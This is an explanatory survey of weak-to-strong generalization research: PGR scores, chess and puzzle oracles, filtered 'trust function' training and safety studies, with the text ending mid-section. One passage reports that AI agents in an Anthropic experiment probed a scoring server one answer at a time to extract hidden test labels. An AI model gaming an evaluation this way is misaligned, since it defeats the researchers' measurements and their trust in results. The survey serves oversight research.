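# Do weak-to-strong results from chess and other rule-bound problems carry over to honesty, harm and research quality?

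## What weak-to-strong experiments measure and why games supply the answers

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model learns a task from a less capable supervisor and ends up better at it than the supervisor. AI safety researchers study it because people increasingly have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

A standard way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. Jan Leike (2023) said in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, that AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks models can do, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays roughly constant. He expected RLHF to start failing once models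 could do tasks too hard for people to reliably evaluate.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

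### The experiment and its score

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to test, so the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

The team fine-tuned the small model on correct labels. (Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a bit further on one task.) This model, the *weak supervisor*, then labelled a fresh set of examples, getting some of them wrong. The team fine-tuned the large model, the *strong student*, on those flawed labels alone. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do without poor supervision. They ran these experiments on models from the GPT-4 family, across seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, and on three kinds of task: 22 popular language benchmarks, chess puzzles,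 and the human preference data behind ChatGPT.

Training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever beat its supervisor. The hope is that pretraining has already given the large student model a good representation of the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task is meant. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, offers a Bayesian explanation in which the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's sloppy heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior on the truth.

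To express how far the student gets, Burns and colleagues define the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of a test right, the student 75%, and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. The PGR would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor perfectly and so also scored 60%, 1 if it scored 90%, and negative if it scored below 60%.

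Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, so a PGR means little without the raw scores. When the supervisor already matches the ceiling, there is no gap to recover. EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because all three models scored almost perfectly on them.

Every number in the formula depends on *ground truth*, the labels that researchers treat as correct. They use these labels to train the supervisor and the ceiling model, but not the student, and to score all three models on the test.

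Without ground truth for the test, researchers could still count how often the student and the supervisor agree, but that wouldn't show whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor gets 60 right, and the student gives a different answer on 25. On each of those 25, exactly one of the two models is right. If the student is right on 20 and wrong on 5, it scores 60 + 20 − 5 = 75. If it is right on 5 and wrong on 20, it scores 45. The agreement rate is 75% in both cases, but with the ceiling at 90, PGR is 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second.

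A PGR contains so much of the ground truth that AI agents in a later experiment could recover correct answers from it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents at Anthropic try to invent better weak-to-strong methods. They kept the test labels on a separate server, which took in predictions and returned only a PGR. The agents worked out that they could change only one answer and check which version scored higher, which gave them the correct label for that question.

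Burns and colleagues used ground-truth labels in their experiment, but they accept that nobody will have them for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model happens to generalize in the desired direction, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### Oracles

So researchers need test tasks with answers, but the requirements for a good test task conflict, as Leike also explained in 2023. The task should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to evaluate unaided, and have ground truth. But a real task that people can't evaluate usually has no ground truth, because people would have had to supply it. Games aren't real-world tasks, but they meet the other two requirements.

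They manage this with *oracles*, which are sources of answers that researchers trust as correct. For a game, the oracle is usually a computer program. The chess puzzles in the OpenAI study come from *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021), which took them from the website Lichess. Lichess had used the chess engine Stockfish to search 200 million of its users' games for positions with a single best next move. Stockfish's move is the label for each puzzle. People supply only the difficulty rating. Players of known strength attempt each puzzle, and its rating goes up or down with their results until it settles.

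Weak-to-strong researchers still use chess puzzles. The Lichess collection now holds over 5 million positions from 300 million games, according to *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026). In *Trust Functions* (2026), the model receives a description of the board and outputs one move, which counts as correct if it matches the label.

For Sudoku, the oracle is a constraint solver, a program that takes the partly filled grid and the rule against repeating a digit in any row, column or box. It tries digits and backs out of each dead end until the grid is complete. The solver can also provide the difficulty rating. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) separates easy puzzles from hard ones by the number of times a solver has to back out, with a threshold of 38.

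For code, researchers use unit tests, small programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. Unit tests are less reliable than a Sudoku solver, because code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. But they are very convenient. On one set of coding problems, the agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues wrote unit tests, ran them, and took the labels from the results, without using the weak supervisor or the strong student.

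An oracle can label answers even when no person could have solved the problem. Stockfish plays far better than any human, so it can label positions where a grandmaster would go wrong. The most extreme case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof in November 2026, having made it with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in the proof-checking language Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independent proof checkers had accepted it. There is no human-readable paper, and Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks do not explain the proof.

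That is 17 times as long as the imaginary program that no human could supervise, yet its correctness is settled because a checker can compute whether a piece of Lean code proves a given statement. Human experts only had to make sure that the statement, which is short, was the right one. There is no such checker for whether a program does what its user had in mind.

### What a chess position has that a research report lacks

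Suppose an AI model writes a research report on a new training method that beats the old one. The report gives the score of the best training run but doesn't mention that there were forty runs. Is the report honest?

Answers to "which move is best?" are much easier to score because a chess position has four properties that the report lacks.

| Property | Chess position: which move is best? | Research report: is it honest? |
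|---|---|---|
| Exact correctness | The rules fix the result of every line of play | Reviewers may see deceit, sloppiness or normal practice in the same omission |
| Full observability | The position contains everything that bears on the answer | The text doesn't show the other 39 runs, or what the author believed |
| Fixed rules | A bishop moves as it did last year | Standards of reporting shift as a field's methods do |
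| One agreed objective | Each side plays for the best result it can get | Readers differ on how much completeness to trade for brevity or confidentiality |

A domain is *rule-closed* when its fixed, fully stated rules determine which answers are correct. Chess and Sudoku both qualify.

Rerunning the experiment wouldn't show whether the report was honest either. Burns and colleagues define honesty as reporting what one believes to be true, so an honest report can be wrong and a dishonest one can be right by luck.

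Chess keeps these properties only if researchers set up the task carefully. Schwarzschild and colleagues left castling rights and en passant captures out of their board encoding for convenience, so a model given only that encoding can't always tell which moves are legal. The prompts in *Trust Functions* include both.

A broader distinction, now common in the field, is between *crisp* and *fuzzy* tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) take it from a 2024 essay by Leike in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies. The two are ends of a spectrum. Rule-closed problems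 are at the crisp end, along with much ordinary work that has nothing to do with games.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People label pictures of buses very reliably, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, meaning that people go wrong in a predictable kind of case, so asking more people doesn't average the error out. They point to nineteenth-century physics, where belief in a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, was widespread without good evidence.

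Many of the tasks that oversight is meant for are fuzzy. Leike (2024) gives examples in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: judging which of two responses is less offensive, whether a statement is true, whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions, and what counts as good alignment research. In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that his team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress, and doesn't really know why.

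Researchers can still compute a PGR on a fuzzy task if they use human judgments as ground truth. Burns and colleagues did this with the ChatGPT preference data, but the score can't be more reliable than the raters.

### Carrying over a skill and carrying over a conclusion

When someone asks whether results from chess transfer to honesty, they could mean either of two things.

The question might be whether a skill transfers, so that a model trained on chess, mathematics and code becomes better at judging research reports. Some people in the field expect that reinforcement learning on a widening range of checkable tasks will also improve performance on fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for tasks that are hard to supervise. They think models write well because human feedback on writing is reliable, which doesn't help where the feedback is flawed.

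The question may also be whether a training method carries over. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain way of training on weak labels gives a high PGR on chess puzzles. She could then test whether the same method does well on honesty by using it to train a fresh copy of the large model, which has never trained on those puzzles, on weak labels about honesty. Wen and colleagues ran this kind of test between other domains. They took two methods that their agents had found on chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and code. One worked on both, and the other worked on mathematics but failed on code.

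Chess practice might not improve a model's judgement of honesty even if the same training method works for both, or it might improve that judgement even if the method doesn't work for honesty. Weak-to-strong experiments on games are meant to inform the choice of training methods, so their value for oversight depends on *carry-over*, which here means that a conclusion about a training method holds in a domain other than the one where researchers measured it.

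There are three main views on how well weak-to-strong results from rule-bound problems carry over to honesty, harm and research quality. The results may be too optimistic, because games offer the student help that it won't have on the tasks that matter. They may be uninformative, because without ground truth for those tasks, nobody can check whether methods that succeed on games also succeed there. Or they may be useful as an upper bound, because a method that fails even with exact answers and fixed rules is unlikely to do better without them.

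## What has been measured in each domain

Weak-to-strong scores exist for language benchmarks, chess, mathematics, human preferences and a few safety tasks. They are hard to compare because the models, the training and sometimes the formula differ between studies. The 2023 OpenAI study is old, but it compared three domains using models from one family.

### Language, chess and preferences in 2023

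In the simplest form of weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues call *naive*, the student model trains on the weak labels as they are, with no added method for detecting their errors or limiting their effect.

For the language benchmarks, the team turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question becomes several items, each asking whether one of the options is right. Random guessing scores 50%. The ground truth is the answer that came with the dataset. Naive training recovered more than 20% of the gap even when a very weak supervisor trained a far larger student. The share of the gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

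In chess, the model received the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to write the next move. Each supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language tasks. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The models could already play a little before fine-tuning because their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher.

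The third task used the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, trained to predict which of two replies a person will prefer. The ground truth is a human labeller's choice. Naive training usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the student was only moderately larger than its supervisor.

So chess lay between the other two. If exact answers were what made weak-to-strong training work, chess should have come first.

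Differences in the tasks and the training complicate that comparison, though. A chess position offers dozens of legal moves, while a language item has only two possible answers. Students went through the chess data five times, the language data twice and the preference data once. The team stopped training early only on the language tasks, at the point where the student agreed best with held-out weak labels. A student that trains longer on flawed labels can learn more of their flaws. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point, which the team could find only by using the ground truth, gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Some of the gap between language and chess may therefore come from differences in training.

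The 22 language datasets also include four on moral judgement, from a collection called ETHICS. In one, the model judges whether an excuse is valid, and in another, whether a statement about fairness is reasonable. Burns and colleagues hid the dataset names in their charts for confidentiality, so the charts don't show how results on these four compare with results on the science questions.

EleutherAI named its datasets when it repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It set aside four datasets because every model was nearly perfect on them, and three of those were from ETHICS. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to be that good at ethics, so these three datasets, at least as prepared for the experiment, are probably easier than their name suggests. Llama 3 8B beat its supervisor on all 21 remaining datasets.

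### Language results vary as much as the domains do

Results vary widely across language benchmarks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on labels from GPT-2. Naive PGR was 46.0% on SciQ (science questions), 21.4% on CosmosQA (reading comprehension and common sense) and 3.9% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). On BoolQ, the supervisor got 64.9% of questions right, the student 65.9% and the ceiling model 89.9%.

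Using a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, raised PGR on BoolQ to 17.6% but barely changed it on the other two datasets (44.8% and 21.2%). All three datasets have agreed answers, yet PGR on one of them was below the typical result for ChatGPT preferences in 2023.

Student size also matters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studies weak supervision when the data change between training and use. With GPT-2 as supervisor, average naive PGR was 29.5% for a Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters and 11.0% for one with 0.5 billion. For Llama students, it was 16.7% with 8 billion parameters and 3.3% with 1 billion.

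Choosing one dataset and one pair of models for each domain could therefore produce almost any ranking of the domains by PGR. A single PGR for "language" or "chess" means little unless the weak and strong models are also named.

### Chess with a filter for bad labels

The chess results of 2023 have since been overtaken. *Trust Functions*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trains students only on those weak labels that are probably right. It works like this:

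1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers. This is the *teacher*, the paper's word for the weak supervisor. Without this step the models hardly ever write a valid move, so every untrained model scores zero.
2. The teacher then solves another set of puzzles whose answers the researchers know, and they mark each of its moves right or wrong.
3. As the teacher writes a move, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, known as its internal activations. The researchers take the list from the last layer at the last piece of text the teacher writes. They train a small network, the *trust function*, to predict from this list whether the move is right.
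4. The teacher labels a large pool of fresh puzzles. The trust function gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the student trains on the 50,000 labels with the highest scores.

The teacher's activations contain a lot of information about whether a move is right. In a test with a small Qwen3 teacher, the trust function had an AUC of 0.96, meaning it scored a randomly chosen right move above a randomly chosen wrong one 96% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. AUC fell to 0.74 when the network read the activations at the end of the question, before the teacher had written its move.

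The Qwen3 teacher finds the right move in only 6.9% of test puzzles, but 95.3% of the labels that pass the filter are right. The filter can be this strict because there are millions of Lichess puzzles to choose from.

The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved. "Naive" students train on 50,000 weak labels picked at random, and the ceiling models train on 50,000 correct labels. The PGRs are calculated from the paper's scores.

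| Teacher (score) | Student | Naive | Filtered | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-1B | 34.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 | 67.4% | 96.7% |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 34.8% | 52.0% |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 37.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 46.3% | 107.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 94.4% | 114.9% |
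| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 68.4% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 89.0% | 103.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 94.5% | 112.7% |

Filtering beats naive training in every row, but its benefit varies by model family, even though the game, puzzles and method are the same. In the Qwen3 family, it closes essentially the whole gap, and four of the five students score significantly higher than their counterparts trained on correct answers. In the OLMo2 family, the two larger students score more than 11 points below theirs.

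If the Qwen3 teacher does as badly on the pool as on the test, about 93% of the naive labels are wrong. The 14B student trained on them still solves 38.1% of the puzzles, compared with 39.9% for one trained on correct labels. Perhaps much of the training only teaches a model to write its move in the required form.

These PGRs are not directly comparable with those of the 2023 study, where the supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles. The teachers here are weak partly because they trained on fewer. OLMo2-1B scores 28.5% as a teacher, after training on 10,000 puzzles, but 37.7% after training on 50,000 correct answers, only 0.6 points below the naive 13B student. A better-trained teacher would also give better labels, so it isn't clear what its student would score. Still, some of the 13B student's 37.7% PGR probably reflects its teacher's short training. The short training matters less for the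 larger Qwen3 students. The 14B student scores far above the 14.9% that the smallest Qwen3 model reaches when trained on correct answers.

### A chain of teachers

A student model that outperforms its teacher can then teach the next student. *Trust Functions* did this with a chain of increasingly large Qwen3 models, starting with Qwen3-0.6B and filtering the labels at each step. The last model, Qwen3-14B, solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 40.0% from training on the puzzle answers.

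Two other results help to show where the gain comes from. Qwen3-14B got 44.1% with filtered labels straight from the smallest teacher, and 46.1% with filtered labels from Qwen3-8B. A chain without filtering reached only 39.1%, barely more than the 38.1% from naive training in a single step. So most of the improvement depends on the filter, and the chain adds a few points on top. (Burns and colleagues had already tried chains of this kind on chess, without a filter, and saw gains.)

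The trust function used as the filter has to be trained on ground-truth labels. It worked best with 50,000 labelled puzzles, as many as the ceiling model trains on. With 1,000 it was usable (AUC 0.84), and with 100 it was poor (AUC 0.76). It takes the activations of one particular teacher as input, so each new teacher in the chain needs a new trust function. Correct chess moves are easy to obtain, so this is no obstacle in chess, but the 48.2% result depended on ground-truth labels as well as weak supervision.

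### One result, two scores

*Trust Functions* doesn't report PGR. It uses a measure called *recovery*, which looks similar:

recovery = (student score − untrained student's score) / (ceiling score − untrained student's score)

PGR measures the student's gain from the supervisor's score, while recovery measures it from the student's own score before training. In the example of the OLMo2-13B student trained with naive labels, the supervisor scores 28.5, the student 38.3, and the ceiling model 54.5. Before training, the student scores 0 because it can't write a valid move.

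- Recovery = (38.3 − 0) / (54.5 − 0) = 70.3%
- PGR = (38.3 − 28.5) / (54.5 − 28.5) = 9.8 / 26.0 = 37.7%

Anyone who set the 70.3% beside the chess PGRs of 2023 would think that naive training had improved far more than it has.

PGR can also be much higher than recovery. The paper's "world knowledge" domain consists of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. The OLMo2-1B teacher scores 43.1, the naively trained 13B student 74.7, and the ceiling model 81.2, so PGR is 82.9%. But the 13B model already scores 73.8 before training on the weak labels, which add less than one point. Recovery, measured from that starting score, is 12.2%.

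The algebra is simple. If *s* is the student's score, *c* the ceiling and *b* the baseline, both measures have the form

(s − b) / (c − b) = 1 − (c − s) / (c − b)

Recovery measures the student's gain from the untrained student's score, while performance gap recovered (PGR) measures it from the teacher's score. As long as the trained student is below the ceiling, the measure with the lower baseline gives the higher result. In chess, the untrained student scores far below the teacher, so recovery is higher than PGR. In world knowledge, the untrained student scores far above the teacher, so PGR is higher. A high PGR therefore doesn't show that weak supervision taught the student anything or drew out what it already knew. The student may have been better than the teacher from the start, and the weak labels may have done it little harm.

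The mathematics results in the same paper also show this. The test is AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The Qwen3-1.7B teacher scores 4.3%. The larger Qwen3-8B student scores 18.9% untrained, 26.0% after naive training, 26.6% after filtered training and 27.4% after training with correct answers. Naive training gives a PGR of 93.9%, but the untrained student would already have a PGR of 63%.

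Naive training does not always improve performance in mathematics. The researchers also had Gemma 3 1B teach Llama 3.1 8B, in part because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even from rewards unrelated to the right answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama fell from 45.8% before naive training to 43.0% after it, slightly below its teacher's 43.5%. With filtered labels it rose to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct labels.

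Performance gap recovered (PGR) is supposed to show how much of the student's full ability the training has reached. But the score used for full ability comes from one particular training run, and a student can exceed it. The Qwen3-14B student has a PGR of 112.7%.

The ceiling run can be mediocre. Qwen3-4B solved 38.7% of the test puzzles after training on 25,000 correct answers, but 36.3% after 50,000. The ceiling model also trains on a random selection of puzzles, while the filter tends to keep easier ones. When the researchers kept the 14B student's filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6%, about the same as with the teacher's moves and well above the ceiling's 39.9%. (Some puzzles have more than one good move, so the official answer isn't always an improvement.) This suggests the filtered student beat its ceiling mainly because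 it trained on a better set of puzzles. The puzzles being easier doesn't fully explain the gain, since naive training on puzzles of matching difficulty gave the 14B student only 35.9%.

If the ceiling were 43.6%, the filtered student's PGR would be 101% instead of 113%. For the larger OLMo2 students, the ceiling is far enough away that its exact value matters less.

### Easy puzzles, hard puzzles and other games

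Weak supervisors tend to be right on easy cases and wrong on hard ones. Researchers can isolate this pattern by training a model on easy problems with correct answers and testing it on hard problems. They call this *easy-to-hard generalization*.

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned chess models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse, even though the training labels were perfect and the rules of chess are the same at every level.

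Other puzzles suit this kind of test well, because researchers can set the difficulty:

- **Sudoku.** *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a set in which a solver has to back out of a wrong guess 22 times per puzzle on average. In an earlier set of handmade puzzles, the average was 0.45.
- **Mazes.** *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025) trains on 1,000 of the Sudoku puzzles and tests on 422,786. It also has models find the best path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, and keeps only the mazes whose shortest paths are the longest.
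- **Logic puzzles.** In Knights and Knaves, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which. The puzzles in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) have between two and eight characters, and get harder as the number grows.

Knights and Knaves is an example of *satisfiability*, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions. A knight's statement must be true and a knave's must be false. In one puzzle, A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knaves". If *a* stands for "A is a knight" and *b* for "B is a knight", then *a* must equal "not *b*", and *b* must equal "not *a* and not *b*". Of the four combinations, only the one where A is a knight and B is a knave meets both conditions. A solver can check this for any number of characters.

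In these three works the training signal comes from correct solutions or from a solver, not from a weaker model, so there is no PGR to compare with chess. They would be easy to convert into weak-to-strong tests, since a solver can supply ground truth for any number of new puzzles. *ClassicLogic* (2026), a benchmark of four puzzle games, gives some sign that hard puzzles would be difficult here too. It found that performance fell a lot when models had to combine and apply the strategies it classes as hard.

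### Safety, toxicity and legal reasoning

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) tests weak-to-strong generalization on tasks closer to those oversight is meant for. The models it uses, GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2, are tiny and old.

In the safety task, the model has to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The supervisor, GPT-2 small, scored 0.725. The student, GPT-2 medium, scored 0.750, and the ceiling model scored 0.863. The student recovered 0.025 of the 0.138 gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of about 18%. This is in the same range as the ChatGPT preference results.

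The unsafe requests came from two safety-testing collections. These had too few safe requests, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to write more. One published example is "Discuss the role of humor in coping with life's challenges." A model could probably sort many of the requests by style, without learning what makes a request harmful.

The researchers also tried to improve the labels by training several supervisors and combining their votes. This raised the supervisor's score to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754. PGR fell from 18.1% to 17.4% because the supervisor gained more than the student, so choosing a method by PGR alone would have meant rejecting the one that produced the better student.

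For toxicity, the models continue a piece of text, and the ground truth is a score from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. Lower is better. The average was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. The paper gives a PGR of 0.373, but its own scores give

(0.259 − 0.222) / (0.259 − 0.200) = 0.037 / 0.059 = 0.627

The printed figure is the share of the gap that is still open (0.022 / 0.059). The corrected figure, the share closed, is 63%. This is far above the 18% for the safety task, but it is hard to tell how much real improvement it reflects, because a model can also lower its toxicity score by writing nonsense. For example, one of the student's continuations includes the words "i will be a new york city, i am a black knight", and Perspective API reasonably scored it as less toxic than the weak model's continuation.

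The legal task is a reading task in which the model gets a question about privacy and an excerpt from a privacy policy, and decides whether the excerpt is relevant. The ground truth is the label in an existing legal benchmark. Ye and colleagues report that the student improved on its supervisor, but they show the scores only in a chart.

### Other work on harm and trustworthiness

Later studies take their ground truth for harm from several sources. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses one preference dataset for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, and treats their labels as correct. Its students are pretraining snapshots of two language models, 317 of OLMo-7B and 154 of Pythia-6.9B, so the researchers can trace how weak-to-strong training changes as pretraining goes on.

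*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* uses ChatGPT-4o to judge whether a student's answer is less harmful than the one the dataset marks as preferred. In an example about a lethal poison, only two models gave answers that ChatGPT-4o rated above the dataset's. One was trained on correct labels, and the other with the paper's new method for combining several weak supervisors. Because the ground truth is one model's judgment, a student could score well by sharing that model's errors.

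*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) trains small language models for safety with cheap, imperfect supervision. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters scored its models 7.9% higher on safety and 2.7% higher on helpfulness than models trained on PKU-RLHF, an established safety dataset. Its method needed between a sixth and an eleventh as much training data. This is encouraging, but the study compares two ways of training the same kind of model. The comparison includes no score for the weak supervisor and no ceiling, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between them the training closed.

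*Generalizing Trust* (2025) tests whether a student is more trustworthy than its supervisor. It looks at fairness, privacy, robustness to unfamiliar data and robustness to inputs designed to fool the model. Researchers can calculate these from a model's behaviour. For privacy, they measure how much of the model's training data they can extract.

Without any special training, students were more robust than their supervisors but not fairer. The researchers then added a *regularizer*, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the desired property. When they added it only to the supervisor's training, the student surpassed its supervisor only in robustness to unfamiliar data. When they added it to both models' training, the student did better on everything except privacy.

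A student model can outperform its weaker supervisor on a task without doing better on fairness or privacy. For fairness, the supervisor's labels were not enough, so the researchers had to build that goal into the student's own training. They could do this because they had a formula for fairness.

### Truth, honesty and the quality of research

Some ordinary language benchmarks come close to testing truthfulness. Each SciQ item pairs a question with an answer, and the model judges whether the answer is correct. The 46% PGR that Lang and colleagues found therefore applies to telling true answers from false ones, though only for science questions that people can easily check.

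SciQ labels record whether an answer is true, not whether the model believes it, so the SciQ result doesn't measure honesty. To score honesty in the same way, researchers would need ground truth about the model's beliefs, which none of the datasets described above contains.

Judging research has a similar problem with its ground truth. *ScholarEval* (2025) has AI systems evaluate research ideas in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology. It shows one way to score such judgements, though it isn't a weak-to-strong experiment. The researchers turn expert reviews of each idea into a list of points and measure, among other things, how many of them the system's evaluation covers. A language model does the scoring, and the researchers check its agreement with human annotators.

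A system that finds a serious flaw the reviewer missed gets no credit for it on this measure. Stockfish can give a high score to a move that no grandmaster would have found, but coverage only counts matches with one reviewer's points, so it can't show when a system is better than that reviewer. If researchers used coverage to compute a PGR, a student that judged better than the experts could look worse than one that copied them.

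### The results side by side

The PGRs for *Trust Functions* and for toxicity follow from the papers' raw scores. An arrow leads from supervisor to student.

| Domain | Ground truth | Models | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (Burns and colleagues) | Dataset answers | GPT-4 family | PGR, naive | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| 21 language datasets (EleutherAI) | Dataset answers | Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | PGR | Above zero on all 21 |
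| SciQ, CosmosQA, BoolQ (Lang and colleagues) | Dataset answers | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | PGR, naive | 46.0%, 21.4%, 3.9% |
| World knowledge (*Trust Functions*) | Dataset answers | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | PGR, naive | 82.9% (recovery 12.2%) |
| Competition mathematics (*Trust Functions*) | Known final answers | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-8B | PGR | 93.9% naive, 96.5% filtered |
| Chess puzzles (Burns and colleagues) | Puzzle's best move | GPT-4 family | PGR, naive | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across small gaps |
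| Chess puzzles, easy to hard (Burns and colleagues) | Puzzle's best move | GPT-4 family | Accuracy on puzzles rated above 2000 | No gain from training on easy puzzles |
| Chess puzzles (*Trust Functions*) | Puzzle's best move | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | PGR | 37.7% naive, 50.0% filtered |
| Chess puzzles (*Trust Functions*) | Puzzle's best move | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | PGR | 94.5% naive, 112.7% filtered |
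| ChatGPT preferences (Burns and colleagues) | Human labellers' choices | GPT-4 family | PGR, naive | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Unsafe requests (Ye and colleagues) | Safe and unsafe labels on collected and ChatGPT-written requests | GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | PGR, naive | 18.1% |
| Toxic text (Ye and colleagues) | Perspective API scores | GPT-1 and GPT-2 | PGR | 62.7% (printed as 37.3%) |
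| Safety of answers (*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*) | Human ratings from 1 to 5 | Small language models | Difference from training on PKU-RLHF | 7.9% higher |

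## Whether a method that works in one domain works in another

To test whether a conclusion about a method carries over from one domain to another, researchers have to apply the same method unchanged in the second domain. Comparing scores between domains isn't enough. Few studies set out to run this test, but several tried the same method in more than one domain.

### Three remedies from 2023

Burns and colleagues tried to improve on naive training in all three of their domains and found that a different method worked best in each.

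For chess, the method that helped was *bootstrapping*, the unfiltered chain of models mentioned earlier. The team put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student, and each model labelled a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the next. Naive training on chess works best when supervisor and student are close in size. This suggested that several small steps in size would work better than one large one, and they did, especially for the largest students.

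In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the ChatGPT preferences. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising because naive PGR doesn't fall in either setting as the student gets larger, so there is no drop for shorter steps to prevent.

A later chess result fits their explanation. In *Trust Functions*, naive PGR is at least as high for the larger Qwen3 students as for the smallest, and bootstrapping through an unfiltered chain of models raised the share of puzzles solved by only one percentage point. Bootstrapping helped much more in the earlier chess experiment, where naive PGR fell as the distance between supervisor and student grew. Whether naive PGR falls in this way may predict the benefit of bootstrapping better than whether the task has exact answers.

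For the language tasks, the best method was an *auxiliary confidence loss*. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. In naive training, it measures how far the student's prediction is from the weak label. The new loss adds a second term, which measures how far the student's prediction is from the student's own answer after rounding to a plain yes or no:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(prediction, weak label) + α · CE(prediction, rounded prediction)

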